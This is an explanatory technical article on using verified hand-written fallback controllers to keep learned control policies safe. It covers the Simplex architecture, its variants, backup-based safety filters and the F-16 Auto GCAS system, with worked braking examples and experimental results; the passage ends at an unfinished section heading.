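# When an imperfect hand-written policy should serve as a fallback for a learned one

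## What a hand-written fallback can and cannot guarantee

A policy is a rule that chooses an action from what a system observes, such as the rule that runs a thermostat, an autopilot or a driverless car. Engineers can write the rule by hand, in which case they usually call it a controller, or have a computer learn it through training, usually as a neural network. A learned policy often performs better than a hand-written one, but it is hard to predict what it will do in a situation that the tests left out. Engineers can keep the hand-written controller as a fallback that takes over when there is reason to distrust the learned policy. Whether this is worth doing depends on what the fallback guarantees.

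For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the *state* is the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and the *actions* are braking, coasting and accelerating. After each action, the car is in a new state and receives a *reward*, a number the designer chose beforehand, such as a small positive one for each metre of progress and a large negative one for a crash. The *return* is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counted for less. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trying actions, often in simulation, and shifting the policy towards those that led to a higher return. The *failure set* is the set of states the car must never enter, which in this example are collisions.

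### Why a braking rule is easier to verify than a network

A natural hand-written policy for this car is to brake unless there is room to do something else. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, worked out how much room that is. Their robot can brake with a deceleration of at least b, accelerates at no more than A, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. From speed v it needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. It may accelerate only if its distance from the obstacle is greater than

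v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The added term covers the distance the robot travels while speeding up for one full decision cycle, plus the extra braking distance its higher speed then requires. For a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the threshold is 40 + 2.8 = 42.8 metres.

The core of the proof is that if the gap is greater than the stopping distance, v²/2b, at the start of a cycle, it is still greater at the end. If the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. The rule allows the car to accelerate only if the gap will still be greater than the stopping distance at the end of the cycle. The condition therefore holds after every cycle, and the car never hits the obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues used a program that checks formal proofs to prove this for all values of A, b and ε, and for curved paths as well.

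A neural network offers no such inequality to reason from. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that deciding whether a network can produce a given kind of output from a given kind of input is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer and a single output, so no known method avoids an explosion in computing time in the worst case.

Some cases are easier than the worst case, though, and the tools have improved. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that takes a box of states and computes a guaranteed lower bound on a quantity that has to stay positive. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box into smaller ones and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes in parallel. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

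Large neural networks are still hard to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes neural network verification as an open problem. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in that competition have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. One image classifier there has 138 million parameters, but the property to be verified is whether small changes to a picture alter its label, not how a vehicle behaves over time. Tools that examine the actual program code, including rounding errors, reach their limit at even smaller networks, of 64 to 512 neurons, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). A small learned policy with a handful of inputs may well get its own proof, which would weaken the case for a fallback. Such a proof is much less likely for a large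 network that drives from camera images.

### Readable, verified and correct

People who prefer hand-written controllers often confuse three properties. A policy is readable if a person can understand it, verified if someone has proved that it meets a stated specification, and correct if it does what its users need in practice.

Writing a policy out as explicit rules does not even guarantee that people can read it. A policy with ten thousand branches is not much easier to read than a neural network. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a way to train policies in the form of programs, partly so that people could inspect them. But Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, point out that such a policy also has to be compact enough to read and simulate.

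Readable code can also be wrong. TimSort, a hand-written sorting program that runs on billions of devices, contained a bug that could make it crash. De Gouw and de Boer found the bug when they tried to prove the program correct. In *Proving JDK’s Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich report that the sorting program they studied was correct. However, its source code stated that a certain condition was always true when it was not, which would have misled a careful reader.

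Verified code can go wrong too, most simply when its specification is too weak. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function named "inc" that subtracts one from its input. If the specification requires only that the function turn integers into integers, it passes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, 2026) describes tests of a version of the compression library zlib. AI agents had written it and proved, in the proof language Lean, that decompression exactly undoes compression. About 105 million automated test runs found no memory error in the application code, but they did find a crash in a file-reading module that the proofs didn't cover and a memory error in the Lean runtime, which all such proofs assume is correct. The proof checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026)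 presents a bogus proof that several versions of Lean accepted.

For a controller, the least reliable part of the guarantee is more likely to be the model of the physics. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification can show the absence of bugs in a model but "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

### Two senses of "imperfect"

A fallback can be imperfect because it performs worse than the learned policy. The braking rule is safe, but it loses time by braking sooner than necessary. If it allows for obstacles that move at up to 2 m/s, the threshold for the car above rises from 42.8 to about 51 metres, even when the pedestrian is walking away. Mitsch and colleagues also measure distance in a way that simplifies the proof's arithmetic, which can require up to 41% more room than is physically necessary for an obstacle on the diagonal.

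A fallback can also be imperfect because its guarantee depends on a model that may be wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5. If the car accelerates for one last cycle at the 42.8-metre threshold and then brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s (32 km/h), even though the code ran as written and the proof contains no mistake.

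Fixing one of these faults tends to make the other worse. If the designers set b = 4 in the rule, the guarantee would hold on the wet road, but the threshold would be 53 metres on dry roads too. The same trade-off arises wherever a worst-case assumption sets the limits for ordinary operation.

### Safety on every run, or a good average

A guaranteed minimum, or floor, can apply either to safety on every run, meaning the system never enters the failure set, or to average return, meaning the policy earns at least a given amount on average over many runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the corresponding distinction between limits on expected cost and limits that hold with probability 1.

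*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of the difference between limiting damage in every run and limiting it on average. At each step an agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right, which ends both. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If damage may not exceed 5 *on average*, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies earn an average return of 5, but under the average limit a third of runs do more than 5 units of damage, and about one run in 38 does 20 or more.

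A limit on average cost can also bound the probability that a run fails. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to choose the costs so that, ignoring discounting, the expected number of unsafe time steps in a run is at most δ. Every failed run contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of failure is also at most δ. The converse does not hold, because a policy that fails in only 1% of runs but spends fifty steps in an unsafe state each time has an expected count of 0.5. The average limit is therefore stricter than necessary for keeping the failure probability at or below δ, and for any δ above zero it still does not guarantee that every run is safe.

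The braking rule guarantees a minimum level of safety on every run but no minimum return, because a car that stops and never moves again still obeys it. Mitsch and colleagues needed separate proofs that a robot following their rules can still reach its goal.

### Sorting with a program that nobody can verify

The idea of pairing a strong but doubtful component with a weak but proven one is older than its use with neural networks. Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose that engineers have verified bubble sort, a slow method that keeps swapping neighbouring items until they are in order, but cannot verify a much faster program. The critical property is that the list comes out sorted. Speed is only desirable. Sha's system works as follows:

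1. The two programs run in separate virtual machines, so that a fault in one cannot damage the other.
2. The fast program handles the list only through a small verified object, which lets it rearrange items but not change, add or delete any.
3. A timer starts, set to the speed that the fast program promises.
4. If the fast program finishes in time, the verified object goes through the list once to check the order. A sorted list becomes the output.
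5. If the time runs out or the check fails, bubble sort does the job.

An output can be wrong only if it has the wrong items or has them in the wrong order. Step 2 rules out wrong items, step 4 catches wrong ordering, and the timer deals with a program that never finishes. The result is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a human could take the program's place. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarises an earlier version from Sha's 2001 article. It fed the fast program's output into bubble sort, which needs only one pass over a sorted list, but it didn't protect against a program that loses items or hangs.

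The guarantee on speed is much weaker. For a million items, a fast sort needs roughly 20 million comparisons and bubble sort up to 500 billion, about 25,000 times as many. In the worst case, the user waits for the timer and then for bubble sort. Sha notes that a faster verified fallback would improve this guarantee, and such programs now exist. Beckert and colleagues have verified one of the fastest sorters available, and programs of this class run to about 1,000 lines. With a fallback that fast, the unverified program may no longer be needed.

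Sha argues, in Foo's summary, that a limited budget goes further on a simple component that secures the critical property than on several complex programs that vote. Sha models a program's reliability as e^(−kCt/E), where C is its complexity, E the effort spent on it, t the running time and k a constant. If k, C and t are all 1 and the team has 10 units of effort, a single program works with probability 0.90. If the team splits that effort equally among three programs, each works with probability 0.74, and a majority vote is right with probability 0.83, even if their faults are independent. These numbers deserve little weight because the exponential form is an assumption.

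Sha sets three conditions for the arrangement:

- **Protection:** faults in the unverified component cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that connects the two. Canadian nuclear regulation goes further and requires complete separation of a plant's safety systems from its control systems, as *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* notes.
- **Timeliness:** the simple component runs within its time limits. In the car, the braking command has to arrive within ε seconds, however busy the learned policy keeps the processor.
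- **Fault tolerance:** the simple component works correctly in spite of every fault in the assumed fault model. If the designers did not list brake failure, the guarantee does not extend to it.

### Why control is harder than sorting

The result of a sort is easy to check, and a failed attempt does no harm because bubble sort can still run on the original list. In driving, there is no comparable test of whether "accelerate gently" is the correct command at a given moment, and once the car has carried it out, the previous state is gone.

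Sha's solution is to let the system execute a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller can still recover from the *resulting state*. A fallback's *recoverable set* contains the states from which it can still avoid failure and reach a state that it can hold safely. A component called the *monitor* checks each command and rejects it if it might lead outside this set. At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the obstacle, the monitor allows a request to accelerate, even though the request may be foolish, but it rejects the same request at 42 metres.

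Switching to the fallback at the edge of the failure set is useless. Foo compares it to trying to prevent a collision by stopping a car just before it hits the wall. The fallback has to act while there is still room, so it takes over in some states that the learned policy might have handled well. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, identify this as a key source of excess caution in monitors of this type, which often test whether a backup manoeuvre is feasible, not whether the learned policy would have stayed safe by itself.

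The car's check also relies on a prediction, and so on a model, whereas the sorting system's check and fallback are correct without any assumption about the outside world. The car's check and fallback may both use the same estimate of braking performance. If that estimate is too high for a wet road, the monitor can approve the last acceleration and the fallback can then fail to stop the car.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that a secondary controller, based on control laws developed for the Boeing 747, can handle. Sha counts these laws as simple because they had been in use for over 25 years and engineers understood them well. Long use is evidence that software is reliable but doesn't prove it, since TimSort was widely used for years before researchers found a bug in it.

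Sha's Simplex architecture for control systems is one of several ways to combine a hand-written policy with a learned one. These methods do not all provide the same kind of lower bound on performance.

| Way of combining | What it guarantees | When the hand-written part acts |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to a verified controller (Simplex) | No entry into the failure set, if the model and fault assumptions hold | When the next state might not be recoverable |
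| Restricting actions with a shield, a filter computed from a formal specification | No violation of the specification, if the model of the environment holds | When the learned policy picks a forbidden action |
| Switching in unfamiliar conditions | No safety on every run by itself; at best a statistical bound | When observations look unlike the training data |
| Learning a correction to a controller (residual learning) | Nothing by itself; a cap on the correction limits how far the action can stray from the controller's | At every step, as part of a sum |
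| Changing the old policy only where data support it (safe policy improvement) | With high probability, an average return not much below the old policy's | Where data are too scarce to justify a change |

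## Switching to a verified controller: the Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, the learned policy controls the system for as long as the fallback could still rescue it. To apply this rule, the monitor needs an exact definition of the recoverable set. Let s be the current state, a an action, and f(s, a) the state one control step later, according to a model of the system. Let β(s) be the action that the fallback would take in state s. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set R as the largest set of states with these properties:

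- R contains no failure state.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R, so a system under the fallback's control never leaves R.

Each fallback has its own recoverable set. A controller that can brake and steer can recover from some states where braking alone would be too late.

### One control cycle, and why it is safe

At every control step, the system does the following:

1. The sensors measure the state s.
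2. The learned policy proposes an action a.
3. The monitor uses the model to predict the next state, f(s, a).
4. If the predicted state is in R, the system executes a.
5. If it is not, the system executes the fallback's action, β(s).

A system that starts in R and follows this cycle never enters the failure set. The proof is by induction. Suppose the state is in R at step t. If the monitor accepts the learned policy's action, the next state is in R because the monitor checked that it would be. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback acts, and the next state is in R by the definition of R. The state therefore always stays in R, which contains no failure state.

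The safety proof doesn't depend on how the learned policy chooses its actions. If it chose them at random, the system would be useless but just as safe. R also doesn't have to be the largest possible set. Any smaller set with the same properties works, but it leads to more interventions.

The proof relies on the model, the sensors and the timing. Both the monitor's prediction and the earlier proof that the fallback stays inside R use the model. If wind or worn tyres can change the effect of an action, both have to hold for every effect within an assumed range. The monitor predicts from the measured state, which may differ from the true one. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers observe the full state. They note that it is usually possible to reconstruct hidden parts of it from past measurements, but that this is error-prone. The monitor and the fallback must both finish their calculations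 before the command is due. The induction covers only the moments at which the monitor checks the state, so the designers have to rule out collisions between those moments separately.

If the model is deterministic, the monitor can do the check in step 3 by simulating one step. Otherwise, it can compute all possible next states and test whether they all lie in R. A third method, which needs almost no computation, is to shrink R in advance by the furthest the state can move in one step, and to switch to the fallback whenever the current state is outside the smaller set. However, this also blocks harmless actions near the edge of R.

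### The braking example with a delay

Since the stopping distance is v²/2b, a car d metres from a stationary obstacle is in a recoverable state when v² ≤ 2bd. At 50 metres, with a fallback that brakes at 8 m/s², the highest recoverable speed is √800, or about 28.3 m/s (102 km/h).

This limit applies to a car that brakes immediately. Any other action uses up distance before the monitor's next decision. If a step lasts τ seconds, a coasting car covers vτ metres, so the monitor should allow coasting only if v² ≤ 2b(d − vτ). For τ = 0.1 s, the limit at 50 metres falls to 27.5 m/s, or 27.3 m/s if the car accelerates at 2 m/s² during the step. A car travelling at 28 m/s at that distance is still recoverable, but only if it brakes immediately.

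Suppose the car is 50 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 27 m/s, and the learned policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². The monitor predicts a speed of 27.2 m/s at a distance of 47.29 metres. The highest recoverable speed at that distance is 27.5 m/s, so the monitor allows the action. A tenth of a second later, the policy outputs the same acceleration. The monitor now predicts 27.4 m/s at 44.56 metres, where the limit is 26.7 m/s, so it rejects the action and the fallback brakes. Stopping from 27.2 m/s takes 46.24 of the remaining 47.29 metres, so the car stops about a metre short of the obstacle.

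A lag in the brakes is more serious because it also affects the fallback, and so shrinks R itself. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the highest recoverable speed at 50 metres is only 24.6 m/s.

### When the learned policy gets control back

In early versions of Simplex, according to Phan and colleagues, a rejected action disabled the unverified controller until a person re-enabled it. A learned policy that makes one mistake an hour would spend most of the day switched off. The cycle above instead returns control as soon as the learned policy proposes an acceptable action. This is safe but can cause rapid switching. A car behind a slower lorry might brake hard for one step, gain a little room, accelerate for the next step and then brake again.

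The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control to the learned policy stricter than the condition for taking it away. In one version, Phan and colleagues simulate the next T steps under the learned policy and return control to it only if the monitor would accept every action.

They use a simpler, distance-based rule for a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At top speed, the monitor rejects any action that would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. This is the sum of 0.2 metres for braking, a safety distance of 0.2 metres and 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors' lines of sight. The learned policy regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees at least four steps before the next takeover. The exact size of the extra margin for returning control made little difference in their experiments, and it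 does not affect safety as long as every action of the learned policy must still satisfy the monitor's condition.

### Neural Simplex: retraining after a takeover

Returning control to the learned policy achieves little if it then repeats its mistake. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain the neural network while the fallback is in charge. The network keeps proposing actions, which the system simulates for one step but does not execute. If a proposed action would lead to an unrecoverable state, the training algorithm assigns it a large penalty. Training the network to copy the fallback's actions would be simpler, but might lower its performance toward the fallback's.

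In the main experiment, the rover had to reach a target in a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback stops the rover, turns it in a random safe direction and drives until there is enough room to hand back control. The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting positions. The fallback controlled the rover for about 16 seconds per affected run, which gave the network about 71,000 training updates in total.

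Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback, from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed one in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Three million additional samples of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates concentrated on situations that the rover met. The obstacles were always in the same places, so the results don't show how much the network would improve in a new field. Retraining makes interventions rarer, but the monitor is still needed because eight failures remained and the guarantee depends on the monitor and the fallback.

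A second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and delivers insulin. The fallback can only turn the pump off and cannot remove insulin already delivered. The state can therefore be unrecoverable even while the patient's glucose is normal. The original network produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while the retrained network, after only 61 updates, produced none. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the original network.

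### Black-Box Simplex: a fallback that may be wrong

The safety proof assumes that someone has verified the fallback. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) points out that many papers on Simplex take this for granted, and that the guarantee is lost without it. Verification is hard even for fairly simple controllers if the system's dynamics are nonlinear. Verification tools overestimate the set of states the system might reach, and these errors build up over time. The tool may then find no proof, or prove only a small R.

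Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small R and enlarge it during operation. When the learned policy proposes an action that would leave R, the fallback takes over, and a program tries to prove that the fallback would have handled the rejected state. If the proof succeeds, the program adds that state to R, along with the states the fallback would pass through from there, and the monitor allows them next time. If it fails, the program searches for a short sequence of commands that would lead back into R and adds that sequence to the fallback as a patch.

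Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, do without a verified fallback altogether. Their monitor stores a plan, which is a list of commands whose last entry repeats forever. A plan is *permanently safe* if the system can follow it from the current state without ever failing. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The learned policy proposes a single command.
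2. The fallback builds a plan that starts with this command and then makes the system safe, such as "accelerate for one step, then brake to a standstill and stay there".
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the stored plan.
4. The system executes the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

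The proof is again by induction, but it now shows that the stored plan is always permanently safe. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. Any plan that replaces it is also permanently safe, because the monitor has checked it. After the system executes the first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. The system therefore stays safe as long as it starts with a permanently safe plan, even if both controllers are wrong. For example, if a faulty fallback plans to brake too late, the monitor rejects that plan and the car brakes by following the rest of the last good one.

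The model, the sensors and the monitor still have to be correct. With a bad fallback, the monitor may reject every new plan, which keeps the system safe but stops it from making progress. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the learned policy keeps control at every step. Its commands must be recoverable, the fallback must find a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor must recognise every permanently safe plan. Real components are unlikely to meet these conditions fully.

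Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16 fighters that fly towards one another across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and only the networks in control, two aircraft came within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. With the plan checks and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the checked system kept all the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

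The checks also made the system less intrusive. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone kept them more than 5,300 feet apart, which required large detours. The checked system let them pass 1,600 feet apart and stay closer to their direct routes.

A margin of half a foot would mean little in real flight. The monitor predicted the flights with the same model that moved the simulated aircraft, so these tests could not reveal modelling errors. Computing time could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system made a new decision every two seconds. If one processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds ahead in each cycle.

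In a separate test with seven robots, the monitor did allow for errors in measurement and motion by computing every position each robot might reach, which took about two milliseconds. The range of possible positions widened along the plan because a fixed list of commands cannot correct for drift. A monitor that allows for more uncertainty will therefore reject more plans.

### Several fallbacks, and a test on a real robot

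If different fallbacks can recover from different states, the monitor can accept an action as long as at least one of them could recover from the result. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a system for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. The monitor records which fallback could recover from the result of the last accepted action, and switches to that fallback if none could recover from the result of the next proposed action.

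The robot had two path-following fallbacks. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually gets back to the path sooner. The set of states each can recover from also depends on how sharply the path bends. Jäger and colleagues computed these sets in advance for narrow ranges of curvature, which took about 100 minutes per controller. At run time, the monitor uses only the sets that apply to the stretch ahead, so a sharp bend elsewhere on the route does not restrict the robot on a straight section.

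To prevent rapid switching, the system changes fallbacks during a recovery only if the new one has a shorter worst-case recovery time, which limits the number of changes. The learned policy regains control once the robot is inside a region around the path where deviations provably shrink.

Jäger and colleagues first tested the system in a simulation that matched their model. They reversed the main controller's steering commands for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per configuration, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both fallbacks available, the robot could stray a few centimetres further before one took over, at an average of 0.44 metres from the path compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the two fallbacks on their own.

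The real robot, however, broke the one-metre limit in every configuration when the monitor looked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and in the worst case it ended up more than 11 metres off the path. The model had left out wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues then had the monitor reject any action that would lead outside the recoverable set if continued for ten steps. This was enough for each fallback on its own, but the combination still broke the limit three times in 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. With fifteen steps there were no violations.

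So errors in the model mattered far more than the freedom gained from a second fallback. Jäger and colleagues also found the fifteen-step value by experiment, so the real robot's safety depends on tests as well as the proof. They then drove a street course with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, using a twelve-step prediction. The network needed about one brief intervention per run and stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, but there were only three runs.

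### Two aircraft systems

In the Boeing 777, R corresponds to the range of states that the older, secondary control laws can stabilise. Confidence in those laws comes from long service, not a formal proof. As Sha notes, the 777 also has "triple-triple" redundant hardware, with three flight computers that each have three processing units. Duplicate hardware protects against a broken processor but not against a faulty control law that every copy runs, so the secondary controller covers that case.

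The unverifiable component can also be a person. In one of Sha's examples, a patient operates a morphine pump after surgery, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) similarly protects fighter pilots, who can lose consciousness in a tight turn, or lose their sense of which way is up, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes involved 34 of the Air Force's F-16s and killed 24 people between 1992 and 2004, according to Fabara's *Keeping the warfighter safe* (2012).

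Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began after a short delay, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* divides the prediction into a delay, the manoeuvre itself and a final climb. The delay has the same purpose as the extra control step in the braking example. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Unlike the untrusted component in Simplex, which cannot overrule the fallback, the pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time.

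The system's designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Preventing collisions can reasonably come last because, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, pilots can turn the system off, and a system that annoys them into doing so prevents no collisions. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which were prone to false alarms and could not help an unconscious pilot.

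The designers therefore measured what pilots regard as a nuisance. Test pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The results showed how late a takeover has to be for pilots not to consider it premature. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment when a maximum-performance recovery would still clear the ground. Auto GCAS has to act within this window. If uncertainty about the terrain or the aircraft's performance forces it to act earlier, pilots will find the takeover unnecessary.

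In flight tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The last flight included low-level flying over desert and mountains to look for unwarranted activations. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* quotes an engineer on the test team who saw none, even when the aircraft was low enough to kick up dust. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided unwarranted activations. The study does not report how often these occur in ordinary service, and test pilots may not be typical users.

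The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated the higher figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Neither the laboratory's page nor the manufacturer's is dated, so both counts may leave out recent cases.

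Auto GCAS does not provide a floor in the strict sense of the Simplex proof. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the accidents in the historical record, but that figure is based on pilots flying as they did before they had the system. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots may fly more aggressively if they expect the system to save them every time.

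## How a weak fallback restricts a strong policy

Because the learned policy may go only where the fallback could rescue it, a weak fallback limits performance even when it never takes over.

In the braking example, suppose the designers choose a fallback that brakes at only 3 m/s² instead of 8, perhaps to avoid throwing passengers forward. The highest recoverable speed 50 metres from the obstacle, √(2bd), falls from 28.3 m/s to √300, or 17.3 m/s (62 km/h), even though the brakes, the road and the learned policy haven't changed. The learned policy might well brake at 8 m/s² in time, but the monitor calculates the speed limit from the fallback's braking alone.

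The limit falls by 39% at every distance. If the car's sensors reach 50 metres ahead and an obstacle could stand just beyond, 17.3 m/s is effectively the speed limit for the whole trip, and a kilometre takes 58 seconds instead of 35. But a car travelling through a town at 50 km/h is already below that limit, so the weaker fallback affects it only when an obstacle is within 32 metres, compared with 12 metres for the stronger one. How much the weaker fallback restricts the policy depends on whether good driving involves states that the fallback cannot handle.

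*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes the extreme case. Its fallback has two parts, one that brings a robot to rest and one that keeps it at rest. With the second part alone, the only recoverable states are those where the robot is already at rest, so the monitor blocks any movement.

### Three filters with the same fallback

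Kim and colleagues review backup-based filters and compare three ways of using a fallback. Each needs a set of safe end states, such as a standstill, in which the fallback can hold the system indefinitely.

Bastani's model predictive shielding simulates one plan at every control step, in which the learned policy acts for that step and then the fallback takes over. If the plan avoids the failure set and reaches a safe end state within a fixed time, the system executes the learned policy's action. Otherwise the fallback acts. This is the Simplex cycle, except that a simulation replaces the recoverable set computed in advance.

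The second filter, gatekeeper, simulates the same kind of plan with many switching times. The learned policy might act for 0.1 seconds before the fallback takes over, or 0.2 seconds, and so on up to a limit such as 10 seconds. The filter finds the latest switching time that gives a safe plan. The fallback acts only if no switching time above zero gives a safe plan.

A filter based on backup control barrier functions adjusts the learned policy's action instead of replacing it. The filter simulates the fallback from the current state and records the smallest safety margin h along its path. It then looks for the action closest to the learned policy's choice that does not reduce this margin too quickly. In the simplest version, the margin may shrink at a rate of at most αh, where α is a constant the designers choose, so the limit becomes stricter as the margin gets smaller.

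For the braking car, the margin is the distance that would be left after a full stop, h = d − v²/2b. If the car accelerates at a, this margin changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/b), so the condition becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Take α = 1 per second and a car travelling at 15 m/s, 50 metres from the obstacle. With b = 8, the margin is 35.9 metres and the filter allows accelerations of up to 11 m/s², more than an ordinary car can achieve, so it changes nothing. With b = 3, the margin is 12.5 metres and a may be at most −0.5 m/s². The filter makes the car brake gently, although its speed is still below the limit of 17.3 m/s. (The full method applies the condition at many points along the fallback's path, which is slightly stricter.)

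Kim and colleagues compare the filters by the states in which each leaves the learned policy's action unchanged. They prove two results:

- Wherever model predictive shielding leaves the action unchanged, gatekeeper does too. The reason is simply that the one-step plan is among those that gatekeeper tries.
- Wherever a backup control barrier function leaves the action unchanged, gatekeeper does too, provided that the barrier function is also inactive in all nearby recoverable states. The learned policy can then run for a short time without leaving the recoverable set, and the fallback can take over at the end of that time. The argument fails at the border of the inactive region, where the barrier function might become active an instant later.

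These results compare the filters state by state. They do not prove that gatekeeper intervenes less in every run, because different filters lead the system into different states.

### Safe actions that the filters block

Kim and colleagues use the term "safety evaluation on backup" for the excess caution that comes from testing the fallback's path instead of the learned policy's. In their motorway simulation, the fallback moves the car to an empty lane at the side, across a lane where another vehicle is driving. The car's own lane is clear, so driving straight on is safe. But a lane change in the next few moments might come too close to the other vehicle, so model predictive shielding changes lanes while it still can. By contrast, gatekeeper finds that the car can drive straight on for six seconds and then change lanes, so it does not intervene.

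In a second simulation, a robot has to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback drives the robot into a recess in the wall to wait, or keeps it at the goal if it has reached it. Model predictive shielding and the barrier function send the robot back to the recess every time the obstacle approaches, so the robot never reaches the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot lets the obstacle pass once and then drives to the goal, because a plan that switches to the fallback later is safe.

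| Filter | Corridor: main controller left alone | Corridor: goal reached | Motorway: main controller left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% of the time | No | 60.8% of the time |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The figures are averages over only five trials per scenario. The main controllers were conventional, although the filters would treat a neural network the same way. In the corridor, gatekeeper took about 11 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding, but testing the switching times in parallel removed the difference.

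The extra freedom has another drawback. When gatekeeper accepts a plan that model predictive shielding would reject, the system passes through states in which the fallback could not take over immediately. Until the planned switching time, possibly several seconds later, safety depends on the learned policy and the surroundings behaving as the simulation predicted. A pedestrian who steps out then may leave no safe option. Model predictive shielding needs a correct prediction of the learned policy's behaviour for only one step.

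Kim and colleagues also note that gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding if it searches over too short a period or tries too few switching times. All three filters still depend on the quality of the fallback.

### The cost of the fallback's own actions

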